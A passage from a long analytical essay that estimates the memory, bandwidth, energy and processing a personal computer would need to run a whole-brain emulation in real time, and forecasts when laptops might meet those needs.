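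A thin laptop can shed roughly 50 watts of heat. The top and bottom of the 16-inch MacBook Pro have a combined area of about 0.18 square metres. Still air and radiation carry away around 10 watts per square metre for each degree that a surface is warmer than the room, so a case 20 degrees warmer loses about 35 watts. Fans raise that somewhat. The laptop's adapter is rated at 140 watts because it also has to charge the battery. Thick gaming laptops can shed two or three times as much heat, but they are heavier and louder.

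At 5 picojoules per bit, running the M5 Max's memory at its full 614 GB/s would use about 25 watts, half of that budget. To increase bandwidth much further, laptop makers therefore have to reduce the energy it takes to move each bit, rather than just add more connections.

### How much efficiency conventional chips have left

Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy that a conventional chip could ever use for one operation. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. For 4-bit arithmetic, they assumed 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per operation. Each switch uses at least ten times the Landauer minimum, because a bit stored with less energy would be unreliable. The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its length, its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage) and the square of the voltage. They allowed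 the voltage to fall from about 0.7 volts today to as little as 0.1.

Repeated random draws from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. The size of a multiplication circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to about 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 per joule. Conventional chips therefore have about a 50% chance of becoming more than 207 times as efficient as the H100 before they reach their limit.

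The estimate of the limit has a standard deviation of a factor of five, which gives a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor, the chance that conventional chips ever reach a thousandfold gain is roughly one in six.

At the central estimate, a 50-watt laptop could perform at most about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is more than enough for a mind that needs 10^15 FLOP/s, but the working figure for emulating a particular person is 10^18, almost 70 times what the laptop could supply. If a faithful emulation needs that much processing, no conventional laptop is likely to run one in real time.

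This calculation is optimistic for brain emulation because Ho and colleagues counted the short wires inside the arithmetic unit but not the long ones to memory. To run a mind on 50 watts, a laptop could use only 0.5 picojoules for each spike through a synapse, or about 0.006 picojoules for each of the 80 bits moved per spike. With today's wire capacitance, that is enough to send a bit about a tenth of a millimetre at 0.6 volts, or 3 millimetres at 0.1 volts, so the memory would have to be almost on top of the arithmetic unit.

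### What the brain's 20 watts prove

The brain already works this way, since it stores each synapse's strength where the spike arrives. Sandberg cites a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that one synaptic transmission uses about 0.01 picojoules. A conventional computer would use 400 picojoules, or 40,000 times as much, to move the data for the same event.

The brain runs on 20 watts, so a machine that does what a brain does can fit within a laptop's power budget, but a digital computer may need more power to imitate one. Sandberg calculates that physics limits a 20-watt device at body temperature to about 20 million bit erasures per synapse per second. A detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model of each synapse takes 1.2 million operations per second, which leaves about 17 erasures per operation. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would probably use more than that. A laptop could emulate a brain on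 20 watts only with a simpler model or with hardware that works more like neurons.

Pessimistic power calculations can also go wrong. The physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that matching the brain's efficiency would take 40 doublings, or about 120 years. Sandberg replied that the answer depends almost entirely on the number of operations assumed. At the average efficiency of computers then in use, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations a second, which is higher than most estimates for the brain. H100s could do that many on about 290 megawatts, or 10^15 on 700 watts. Part of the drop in power comes from comparing an average computer with an excellent chip, but most of the remaining disagreement is over how many operations to assume for the brain.

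### What a thousandfold gain would take

The table shows how far a powerful 2026 laptop is from running one emulated mind in real time, assuming 10^14 synapses and one spike per neuron per second. The processing figure also assumes that the laptop is as efficient as an H100.

| | 50-watt laptop, 2026 | One mind | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB | 500 TB | 4,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 614 GB/s | 10^15 bytes/s | 1,600 times |
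| Energy to move data for one synaptic event | 400 picojoules | 0.5 picojoules | 800 times |
| Processing | 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s | 14 to 14,000 times |

At Epoch AI's rates, a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, takes about 23 years for processing and 40 for memory. It would raise a laptop's memory from 128 gigabytes to 128 terabytes. That is about twice what the synapse strengths alone require, but still less than the 500-terabyte minimum.

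There are good reasons to doubt that memory will keep improving for another ten doublings. The capacitance of wires on chips stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between transistor gates is projected to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Stacking memory on top of the processor shortens the wires but traps heat between the layers, which matters most in a thin case. Buyers would also have to want such a machine. Few people need more than 128 GB in a laptop, and manufacturers earn more by selling memory to data centres.

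The main reason for optimism is that AI companies face the same limit and have plenty of money to spend on overcoming it. Techniques for moving data with less energy would probably reach consumer machines eventually, as stacked memory and matrix units did. A mind file could also sit mostly in flash, where the capacity gap is much smaller, since 63 laptops with 8 terabytes of storage each could hold 500 terabytes. Flash would need to become far faster to run the mind in real time. *AI+HW 2035* lists high-bandwidth flash among the technologies to develop.

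The limits Ho and colleagues calculated also apply only to conventional digital chips with separate memory. They exclude chips that compute inside their memory, analogue chips, and reversible computing, which could in principle recover much of the energy that ordinary chips turn into heat. Existing brain-inspired chips are still far from being able to run an emulated mind on a laptop. At Hala Point's rated number of synapses per watt, 50 watts would support 2.5 billion synapses, and a human brain has about 40,000 times as many.

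## How far better software can shrink an emulation

One emulated mind needs about 4,000 times the memory of a powerful 2026 laptop, and better software could close part of that gap on the same chips. Programmers can update the network less often, use simpler neurons, store numbers at lower precision or remove parts that do little. Most of these methods save far more processing than memory. One method cuts memory enormously, but it works only if the emulation doesn't have to preserve a brain's exact wiring.

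### Fewer updates and simpler neurons

Event-driven updating can cut the number of synapse updates 10,000-fold, but it saves no memory, because the program must still store every synapse in case a spike reaches it.

Better software also reduces running time by less than it reduces operations. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly 1% of the processors' combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Messages between processes averaged 357 bytes, but the machine's network links need messages of several kilobytes to approach full speed.

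Feng and colleagues recovered some of the lost time by bundling small messages. A spike took an average of 76 simulation steps to travel from one neuron to the next, and they used this delay to send many messages early. The whole program ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication software. Every spike still took effect at the correct step, so an emulation of a real person could also have this speedup.

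Simpler neuron models save more computation but lose some accuracy. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes about a hundredth of the operations of a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, but *BrainFuse* (2026) reports that Hodgkin-Huxley units track a detailed model of a cortical neuron more closely. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps the equations for the cell body and trains a small artificial network to supply the current that would have flowed in from the dendrites. This hybrid closely matched the voltage of a fully detailed model of a hippocampal neuron and ran up to 10 times faster.

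### Learned models of whole neurons

An artificial network trained to imitate a detailed simulation of a neuron can also replace the entire neuron. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) found that their network needed seven layers mainly because of NMDA receptors, channels that open in response to voltage as well as to a chemical signal. Without these receptors, one hidden layer was enough.

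According to a forum summary of *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, the learned model runs about 2,000 times as fast as the detailed simulation. Emulating a whole brain this way would still take a lot of computation. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the network for a single neuron has 9.2 million parameters, or adjustable numbers.

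*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a much smaller model that matches the same simulated cell. It keeps about 20 internal quantities that fade at different rates, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell. A small network with one hidden layer updates them every millisecond from the incoming spikes. A second version, Branch-ELM, first adds up the input from neighbouring synapses, as a stretch of dendrite might, so the network has fewer inputs to handle.

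The table shows how many parameters each design needed to reach the same standard of spike prediction. The last column assumes that each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond.

| Learned model of one neuron | Parameters | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network, Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10 million | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM, a standard network for sequences | 266,000 | 5 × 10^19 |
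| ELM, Spieler and colleagues | 53,000 | 9 × 10^18 |
| Branch-ELM, Spieler and colleagues | 8,000 | 1.4 × 10^18 |

The last figure is close to the working estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s for emulating a person. If living neurons are no harder to imitate than this simulated one, complex dendrites need not raise the requirement far above that estimate.

The standard of accuracy is less strict than it looks. Spieler and colleagues required a score of 0.991, which means that a millisecond with a spike gets a higher predicted probability than a millisecond without one 99.1% of the time. A neuron that fires once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for every spike, so on average about nine of them get a higher probability than the one with the spike. Many of those nine are probably right next to the spike, where the model's timing is only slightly off. Davison and Appukuttan (2022), in *A faster way to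 model neuronal circuitry*, think learned neurons could make large, detailed circuits practical to simulate. But in a network, one neuron's errors become other neurons' inputs, so a good match for one cell doesn't establish that a brain made of such cells would keep its memories.

Learned neurons can also increase the memory a mind needs. If each of 86 billion neurons had its own 8,000 parameters, the total would be about 7 × 10^14, seven times the number of synapse strengths in the minimum estimate. To avoid this, neurons of the same type would have to share most of their parameters and store only what makes each cell different. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) offers some evidence that this is possible. It describes learned models for particular types of human neuron that reproduce differences between cells in firing rate, spike shape and recovery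 after a spike.

### Smaller numbers and fewer parts

Simulation software often stores each synapse's strength in 32 bits. Using 5 bits instead leaves the addresses the same size, so total storage falls by about 40% with full addresses, or nearly 60% with compressed ones. The 500-terabyte minimum already includes this saving.

Low precision causes few problems while synaptic strengths stay fixed, but it can stop a mind from learning. If 26 levels cover a 60-fold range in equal proportional steps, neighbouring levels differ by about 18%. A learning rule that strengthened a synapse by 1% would have no effect, because the program would round the strength back to its old level. The usual remedy is to round at random, moving the strength up a full level about once in every 18 such events. This gives the right change on average but adds noise to each synapse's history.

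Pruning reduces the number of synapses or neurons. The safest form merges several synapses between the same two cells, as Wang and colleagues did for the fly. Merging would save far less in human cortex, where most connected pairs of neurons share only one synapse.

Removing the weakest synapses saves more but is riskier. Each one has little effect, but a neuron receives thousands of them, and together they can determine whether it fires. Engineers who prune artificial networks usually retrain what remains to make up for the missing connections, but retraining an emulation could overwrite the person's memories.

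Software could also delete neurons that rarely fire, which would save mainly memory. But a neuron that stays silent for months might help recall something the person thinks about once a year, and no short test could distinguish it from a neuron that does nothing.

### Regenerating connections instead of storing them

Knight and Nowotny (2020, final version 2021), in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, found a way to avoid storing synapses. They tested it on an existing model of the vision-related areas of macaque cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. At 32 bits per synapse, which they treat as a typical minimum, storing the synaptic strengths alone would take 97 gigabytes, more than the fast memory of an H100.

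The macaque model in *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* (Tiddia, Golosio and colleagues, 2022) represents one square millimetre from each of 32 areas and divides the neurons into 254 populations. Tracing experiments in monkeys suggest how densely the populations connect, and estimates based on distance fill the gaps. The model's builders had no map of individual synapses, so the model assigns synapses to individual neurons at random, according to those densities.

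An ordinary simulator makes these random choices once, at the start, and stores the results. Knight and Nowotny's program makes them again whenever it needs them:

1. A neuron fires.
2. The program uses that neuron's identity to set the starting value, or seed, of a pseudo-random number generator. The generator's output looks random but depends entirely on the seed.
3. It uses the resulting numbers, along with the rules for that neuron's population, to work out which neurons receive the spike and how strong each connection is.
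4. It adds those strengths to the receiving neurons' inputs and discards the list.

The same seed gives the same list each time the neuron fires, so the program behaves as though it had stored the connections while keeping only the rules. The rules cover 254 × 254, or about 65,000, ordered pairs of populations. At four 32-bit numbers per pair, they would take about one megabyte, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the memory for the strengths. The neurons' voltages and inputs would take less than half a gigabyte even at 100 bytes per neuron.

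*A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) describes a way to make the list with fewer random draws when every possible connection has the same probability p. The program draws the gap to the next target, rather than drawing once for every possible target. If u is a random number between 0 and 1, the gap is ln(u)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. With 10,000 possible targets and a 10% chance of connecting to each, the program makes about 1,000 draws instead of 10,000.

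Regeneration requires extra arithmetic, but a GPU can do it with processing power that would otherwise sit idle while data is fetched from memory.

*Desktop PCs Supercharged to Rival Pricey Supercomputers* (Borfitz, 2021) reports that one GPU took 7.7 minutes to simulate a second of the model's quieter state and 8.4 minutes for a more lifelike resting state. One rack of an IBM Blue Gene/Q supercomputer had taken about 12 minutes in 2018. The two machines gave matching results, so saving memory did not reduce accuracy. Knight told Borfitz that the newest supercomputers were faster than the GPU, but estimated that his method used about a tenth of their energy. Tiddia and colleagues ran the same model with stored connections on 32 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each.

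The idea predates the hardware that made it practical. Carlsmith notes that Eugene Izhikevich used it in 2005 for a simulation whose synapse strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes to store.

Vowles (2021) says in a University of Sussex announcement, *Supercomputer in your bedroom*, that the method lets one desktop PC simulate brain models of "almost unlimited size". This overstates the case because regeneration removes only the memory limit on synapses. A human brain has at least 4,000 times as many synapses as the macaque model. If the running time grew in proportion, the same GPU would take about three weeks to simulate one second. Storing just one 4-byte number for each of 86 billion neurons would also take 344 gigabytes of memory.

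Feng and colleagues measured a more modest saving in a test on 0.78% of their whole-brain model. They first removed index entries for neurons with no targets on a given part of the machine, which cut memory to 65% of the original. Regenerating the synapses then cut it to 21.8%. Most of the remaining memory held the index, which records where each neuron has targets and which rules apply. The whole-brain model needs at least 4,608 nodes, with about 2.7 petabytes of memory in total.

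### Why regeneration fails for a particular person

A rule can regenerate the macaque model's wiring because a rule produced it. Any other set of random connections with the same densities would have worked equally well. A person's synapses come from genes, chance and a lifetime of experience, and nobody has a short rule that produces them.

Searching for a random seed that generates a particular person's wiring wouldn't save storage. A 64-bit seed can produce at most 2^64 different networks. A person's wiring takes about 250 terabytes, or 2 × 10^15 bits, even with compressed addresses, so a seed would need about that many bits to pick it out.

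Tiddia and colleagues point out that regeneration suits only static synapses, because when learning changes a synapse during the run, its new strength has to be stored. GeNN, the simulator that Knight and Nowotny extended, can model learning, but then it has to store the connections. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) describes how GeNN stores connections when synapses are added and removed. Each neuron has a row of targets in memory. The program adds new synapses to the end of the row, and when it removes one, it moves the last synapse into the gap.

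A program could regenerate an initial network from a rule and store only the differences. This works well when there are few differences. For an adult whose wiring differs from the generated network at nearly every synapse, the list of differences would be about as long as a full list of the connections. The rule would still help by predicting which connections are likely, but shorter address codes already use that information.

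Part of Feng and colleagues' saving comes from dropping empty index entries, which works just as well for real wiring because it loses no information. The further fall from 65% to 21.8% depends on synapses that a rule can reproduce.

### What efficiency gains in AI suggest

The best evidence of how quickly software can reduce the hardware needed for a task comes from AI. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated somewhat faster rates of improvement, broadly consistent with the earlier work. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

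If emulation software improved at the same pace, it would close a 4,000-fold gap in 12 halvings, or eight years, without any progress in hardware. One reason to expect similar progress is that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so many easy improvements probably remain. The one component that AI researchers have worked on, the learned model of a cortical neuron, shrank about 1,250-fold in three years, from about 10 million parameters to 8,000. AI's eight-month halving rate would have shrunk it only about 23-fold.

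However, most of AI's measured progress concerns training, which an emulation of a scanned brain largely skips. The consumer-hardware comparison is closer because it concerns running a finished model, but it still compares two different models. The model on the graphics card doesn't contain the older, larger model's parameters, and developers can give it a new architecture, better training data and examples written by larger models. It counts as a success if it answers the test questions as well as the older model did. It may be missing thousands of obscure facts that the older model contained, and few users would notice.

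The developer of an emulation has much less freedom than an AI developer, because better data can't replace obscure personal facts such as the name of a childhood neighbour or the reason for an old quarrel. The rates of software progress in AI are therefore a reasonable guide for parts of an emulation that matter only for what they do, such as the neuron models, the virtual body and the surroundings, but a poor guide for the synapses, which store those facts and take up most of the memory.

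### The information floor

No code can store a brain in fewer bits than it takes to distinguish that brain from all the others it might have been. For a code that preserves every synapse's partner and strength, the compressed figure of 250 terabytes is probably within a small factor of this minimum. A more efficient code could give common strengths shorter labels than rare ones, and better knowledge of the brain's anatomy could further shorten the addresses that identify synapses' partners.

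Preserving a person may take much less data than the compressed wiring. Synapses in a living brain constantly grow, shrink and disappear, yet the person survives. Landauer estimated that people remember less than 200 megabytes over a lifetime, about a millionth of the compressed wiring. The human genome, which guides the growth of a generic human brain, has about 3 billion letters and fits in 750 megabytes. In principle, a program might grow a generic brain from a compact description and then add one person's memories and dispositions.

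Nobody knows how to replace an emulation's wiring with a smaller network that keeps the person's memories and temperament. It would require finding out which features of the wiring hold memories, which hold temperament and which arose by chance as the brain grew. Landauer's estimate of human memory covers only the kinds of memory that experiments can test, and it leaves out most of what makes someone quick to anger or good at the piano.

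Even a mind file small enough to fit on a pocket drive might need racks of machines to run. When a neuron fires, the program must read that neuron's connections immediately, without unpacking the rest of the brain. Address codes that store each neuron's list of connections separately allow this. A code that saved more space by exploiting patterns across the whole brain might force the program to unpack most of the network before running the mind.

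Until researchers can separate a person's memories from the rest of the wiring, merging and pruning might reduce 250 terabytes by a factor of two to five. This is a guess, since nobody has tried it on a mammal's brain. The emulation would still need 400 to 1,000 times the memory of a 128-gigabyte laptop. Improvements in processing could be far larger, but they wouldn't help a machine without enough memory to hold the emulation.

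### How much compression leaves the same mind

Sandberg and Bostrom accept an emulation whose behaviour stays within the range the original might have shown, given the noise in real neurons. A developer could apply the same standard to compression by starting two full copies of a mind from the same state, with different random noise, and measuring how far apart they drift. The developer could then repeat the test with a full copy and a compressed one. If the second pair drifts no further apart than the first, compression has changed the mind's behaviour no more than random noise does.

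This test detects damage to everyday behaviour well but lost memories poorly. A compressed mind might behave like the original for a month and differ only when someone mentions a holiday from 20 years ago. It might not notice the loss and, like a language model trained on a diary, could fill the gap by sincerely describing a holiday that never happened.

Some losses would also matter more than others. In Feng and colleagues' model, about 70 billion of the 86 billion neurons lie outside the cortex, and in a real brain most of those are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. An operator who replaced a person's cerebellum with a generic one, regenerated from rules, would not have to store that part's wiring. The person might still remember their life but lose their handwriting and their skill at tennis. Most people would probably still see them as the same person with an injury.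 If the operator also replaced more and more of the cortex, the result would at some point be someone else, but there's no obvious place to draw the line.

A cap on emulations has to distinguish a smaller copy of a mind from a new program. Suppose a licence permits one running instance of a registered mind. An operator could strip out the childhood memories, keep the professional skills and claim that the result is a new program that needs no licence. If it needed a fifth of the computer memory, five would fit on the hardware of one full mind. All five could compete for work as the original does, so a cap meant to protect wages would have to count each of them, whether or not they are still the same person as the original.

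A cap meant to prevent captivity would also have to count heavily compressed minds, if they can suffer. Otherwise, a captor could escape a rule about copies of a person by deleting enough of the victim's past, which would injure the victim further. For both purposes, a licence would have to cover each running mind, regardless of how closely it resembles the person it came from. Inspectors would then need a way to tell a heavily compressed mind from ordinary software, and comparing a program with a registered mind file might not be enough.

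## When one mind could fit on a personal computer

If simple neuron models are good enough and past trends continue, a powerful laptop could run one mind in real time between the late 2050s and the mid-2070s. The date depends heavily on how much detail the mind needs and how fast it has to run. A single 2026 server could already run a mind hundreds of times slower than real time, if anyone had the necessary brain scan. A mind that needs full electrophysiology simulated may never fit on a laptop.

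### The years in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimated the year in which $1 million would buy enough hardware for each level of detail. It used two trends for processing per dollar, which rises tenfold every 6.4 years for commodity computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. The last column below extends the commodity trend to a $2,000 machine. Because that budget is 500 times smaller, reaching the same processing power takes about 17 more years (2.7 tenfold improvements at 6.4 years each).

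| Level of detail | Memory for $1 million | Processing for $1 million, supercomputer trend | Processing for $1 million, commodity trend | Processing for $2,000, commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 2019 | 2019 | 2042 | 2059 |
| Electrophysiology | 2019 | 2033 | 2068 | 2085 |
| Metabolome | 2029 | 2044 | 2087 | 2104 |

For 2026, the commodity trend predicts about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar and the supercomputer trend about 7 × 10^11. An RTX 5090 falls between the two, at 5 × 10^10 for its launch price and 2 × 10^10 for late-2026 shop prices. If FLOP/s per dollar for consumer graphics cards grows 24% a year from that late-2026 figure, $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in about 2044. The roadmap's estimate of 2042 therefore still looks about right for processing, though this calculation leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer.

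The roadmap's memory forecast was far too optimistic. The forecast was that $1 million would buy 8,000 terabytes by 2019. At the $200 that Dell charges for 8 gigabytes, that much memory would cost $200 million in 2026. Even at a sixth of that price, roughly the level before the recent shortage, it would cost $33 million. Sandberg and Bostrom expected enough memory to become affordable years before enough processing power, but for a spiking network, memory now looks likely to come later.

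The $2,000 column also covers only price. A machine delivering 10^18 FLOP/s at the central estimate of the efficiency limit for conventional chips would draw about 3,400 watts, more than an ordinary wall socket supplies. Someone might be able to afford such a machine in 2059, but it would draw too much power to be a laptop.

### Sandberg's random scenarios

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the single dates with a probability distribution. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the outcomes. His generated 100,000 scenarios, each in five steps:

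1. Draw a level of detail, usually within one level of electrophysiology, and look up the processing it needs.
2. Draw a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with every factor of ten equally likely.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data on computing per dollar, and find the year when the budget buys enough processing.
4. Draw a starting year for serious scanning research within the next 30 years. Add about 10 years for scanning to succeed, with a standard deviation of 10, and a separate, much more uncertain time for neuroscientists to learn how to turn scans into working models.
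5. Take the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience, as the arrival of the first emulation.

He ran the model on two sets of historical data and also tried plain exponential growth instead of the S-shaped curve. The dates in the table cover only scenarios in which an emulation is eventually built.

| Hardware forecast | Median year | Middle half of scenarios | Hardware arrives last | Scanning arrives last | Neuroscience arrives last |
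|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, data from Koh and Magee | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% | 8% | 35% |
| S-curve, data from Nordhaus | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | usually | seldom | seldom |

Hardware never becomes good enough in 20% of the scenarios on the first row and 51% of those on the second. When these scenarios are included, the median outcome on the second row is that emulation never arrives. Plain exponential growth has no ceiling, yet it gives the latest dates because it follows the slow long-run average and misses the faster progress after 2000. Changing the shape of the curve moves the median by fifty years, compared with five for changing the data.

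Some of the hardware curves are physically impossible. Sandberg's 90% range for 2100 reaches 3 × 10^46 million instructions per second per dollar, about 300 times what his own paper gives as the physical limit for a kilogram of matter. Even his median curve would put around 10^30 instructions per second in a $2,000 laptop. If each instruction erased one bit, a 50-watt laptop would exceed Landauer's limit by a factor of nearly 100 million. The late scenarios in which emulation becomes almost free therefore deserve little weight, and Sandberg himself doubts the most extreme ones.

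He describes the model as largely his own guesses, to be taken with "a great deal of salt". It is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter. It leaves out memory and requires the mind to run in real time.

His dates are for a machine costing at least $1 million, so emulation on a personal computer could come much later. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first emulation will need all the hardware its budget can buy, and hardware would have to become 500 to 500,000 times cheaper before one mind fits on a $2,000 machine. That would take 17 to 36 years at the roadmap's commodity rate, or 29 to 61 at the rate for consumer graphics cards. If scanning or neuroscience is last, there could be no wait at all.

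### Memory and bandwidth set the date

Calculating a separate date for each resource avoids assuming that there will be enough memory. The calculation starts from the 50-watt laptop of 2026, with 128 gigabytes of memory, and the minimum mind, which needs 500 terabytes. Each neuron in that mind fires about once a second.

The number of years needed to close a gap is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For example, memory has to grow 3,900-fold, which is about 12 doublings, or 48 years at one doubling every four years. The table uses three records of past growth: laptops and consumer graphics cards over the last decade, the server chips that Gholami and colleagues studied, and Epoch AI's data on AI chips. For processing, the first and third columns use growth per watt, since a laptop can't draw much more power than it does now.

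| Resource | Gain needed | Consumer machines | Server chips | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing, 10^15 FLOP/s | 14 times | 2039 | 2031 | 2034 |
| Memory bandwidth, 10^15 bytes/s | 1,600 times | 2050 | 2058 | 2071 |
| Memory, 500 terabytes | 3,900 times | 2063 | 2050 | 2074 |
| All three | | 2063 | 2058 | 2074 |

On every record, personal computers reach the required processing speed first, at least 24 years before they meet the last of the three resource requirements. A forecast based only on laptop FLOP/s would put a mind on a personal computer in the 2030s, a generation too early.

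The later dates are more credible than the earlier ones. The server-chip rates cover two decades, and memory has grown more slowly in recent years. Excluding Apple's one-time widening of the memory path, bandwidth in the consumer column grew about 17% a year. At that rate, the column's final date would move from 2063 to 2072. If the memory shortage also kept laptops at 128 gigabytes until 2030, every memory date would be four years later.

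All these dates assume that power isn't the limiting factor. The energy needed to move each bit has to fall about 800-fold before a laptop can run a mind on 50 watts. If it fell by 23% to 40% a year, as the energy for arithmetic does, that would happen between 2046 and 2058, by the time the other resources are ready. But the wires that carry the data have barely improved since 2007, so the energy may fall more slowly than that.

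Arithmetic efficiency has more room to improve. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the efficiency limit implies roughly a 95% chance that conventional chips can reach 10^15 FLOP/s on 50 watts, and a less than 1% chance that they can reach 10^18 FLOP/s on the same power. Both figures assume that the uncertainty in the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

### How far the assumptions move the date

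Sandberg and Bostrom didn't think exact requirements mattered much, because a tenfold increase would delay emulation by only about five years. At the rates for memory and bandwidth, a tenfold improvement takes 7 to 14 years. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the year when the last required resource becomes available.

| Assumption | Consumer machines | Server chips | AI chips |
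|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum mind in real time | 2063 | 2058 | 2074 |
| Software cuts memory and data traffic tenfold | 2053 | 2048 | 2060 |
| Mind runs at a hundredth of real time | 2063 | 2050 | 2074 |
| Mind needs 5 petabytes and 10^16 bytes/s | 2073 | 2068 | 2087 |
| Mind needs 10^18 FLOP/s | 2072 | 2058 | 2074 |
| Mind needs 10^22 FLOP/s | 2117 | 2060 | 2082 |

A tenfold software saving would let a laptop run an emulated mind 10 to 14 years sooner, but only if it reduces memory and data traffic. Compressing the addresses to reach 250 terabytes and then pruning four-fifths of what remains would be enough, though that is at the optimistic end of what seems possible without losing the person. A tenfold saving in arithmetic alone would not change the dates in the first row of the table, because laptops will have enough processing power before they have enough memory and bandwidth.

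Running the emulation slowly has limited benefit because the laptop still has to hold all 500 terabytes. At a hundredth of real time, laptops first have enough bandwidth between 2035 and 2043, but the dates in two of the three columns don't change.

Accepting a slower speed greatly reduces the hardware needed if the operator keeps the mind on storage drives instead of in working memory. Twenty solid-state drives in one server could already run the minimum mind 500 to 5,000 times slower than real time. Laptops could hold it on their own storage by about 2054, if their maximum capacity keeps growing 16% a year from 8 terabytes. But a single laptop drive is much slower than twenty server drives together, so at today's drive speeds the mind would take 10,000 seconds or more to experience one second. A captor who doesn't care about speed could already use a single server, and lacks only the mind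 file.

A larger mind would fit on a laptop about a decade later. The minimum design needs five petabytes at 10^15 synapses, the high estimate for a human brain. Five petabytes is also the top of the estimate for a mind that can learn.

Conventional chips will almost certainly stop getting more efficient before a laptop can reach the speeds in the rows for more processing. The dates in those rows assume that the trend continues. On that assumption, requiring 10^18 FLOP/s delays the laptop in only one column. At 10^22 FLOP/s, a 50-watt machine has 5 × 10^-21 joules for each operation, less than twice the minimum for erasing a single bit, so no ordinary digital laptop could meet the dates in that row. If a faithful emulation needs electrophysiology at the roadmap's operation count, its hardware will stay large until someone builds reversible or brain-like machines, or finds a simpler model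 that works as well.

### From a hall of processors to one chip

The minimum mind is far too large for a laptop today. It would fill the fast memory of about 1,700 top GPUs from 2025, which have 288 gigabytes each. The table shows when it would fit on fewer chips, counting only memory.

| Chips needed for one mind | Memory per chip doubles every 2 years | Memory per chip doubles every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
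| 100 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 8 | 2041 | 2056 |
| 1 | 2047 | 2068 |

Eight GPUs fit in one server, so the hardware needed to run a mind would shrink from something like a small data centre to a single server in 15 to 31 years, well before an ordinary laptop could run one.

Emulations of smaller animals would fit on personal computers first, which would give some warning. The roadmap estimates that a mouse brain has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human brain, so an emulation with the same minimum design would need around 500 gigabytes of memory. At the growth rate of the last decade, laptops should have that much in about 2032, some 30 years before they have enough for a person. A mouse emulation would also require a complete map of a mouse brain, which no one has.

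### Whether hardware comes first or last

The dates so far are for when hardware could run an emulated mind if one were available. An emulation also needs a brain scan and models that turn the scan into working neurons. The order in which the hardware, scan and models arrive determines how much hardware the first emulation takes up.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a similar question about AI, starting from the common argument that cheap hardware matching the brain would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarises their reply. If hardware is the last thing missing, the first human-level system will use nearly all the computing its builders can afford, and they can then add copies only as fast as they add hardware. If software is the last thing missing, hardware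 will have kept improving by the time the software works, and the builders can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. Shulman and Sandberg call this spare capacity a hardware overhang.

*Why early singularities are softer* applies the same reasoning to brain emulation, in case neuroscience holds the field back. The worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, is already an example. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons estimates that a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986. The hardware overhang for a worm has now lasted some 40 years, and there is still no good worm emulation.

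Schons concludes that the central challenge is getting the data to set each neuron's parameters. The best recordings of the worm cover half its neurons for a few minutes while it is held still, and less than a third when it moves freely. Zanichelli and colleagues agree that a lack of data limits models more fundamentally than hardware does. They report that nobody has simultaneously recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons. They also expect single-cell recording to lag far behind mapping for the foreseeable future, so researchers will have to infer much of what neurons do from their structure and chemistry.

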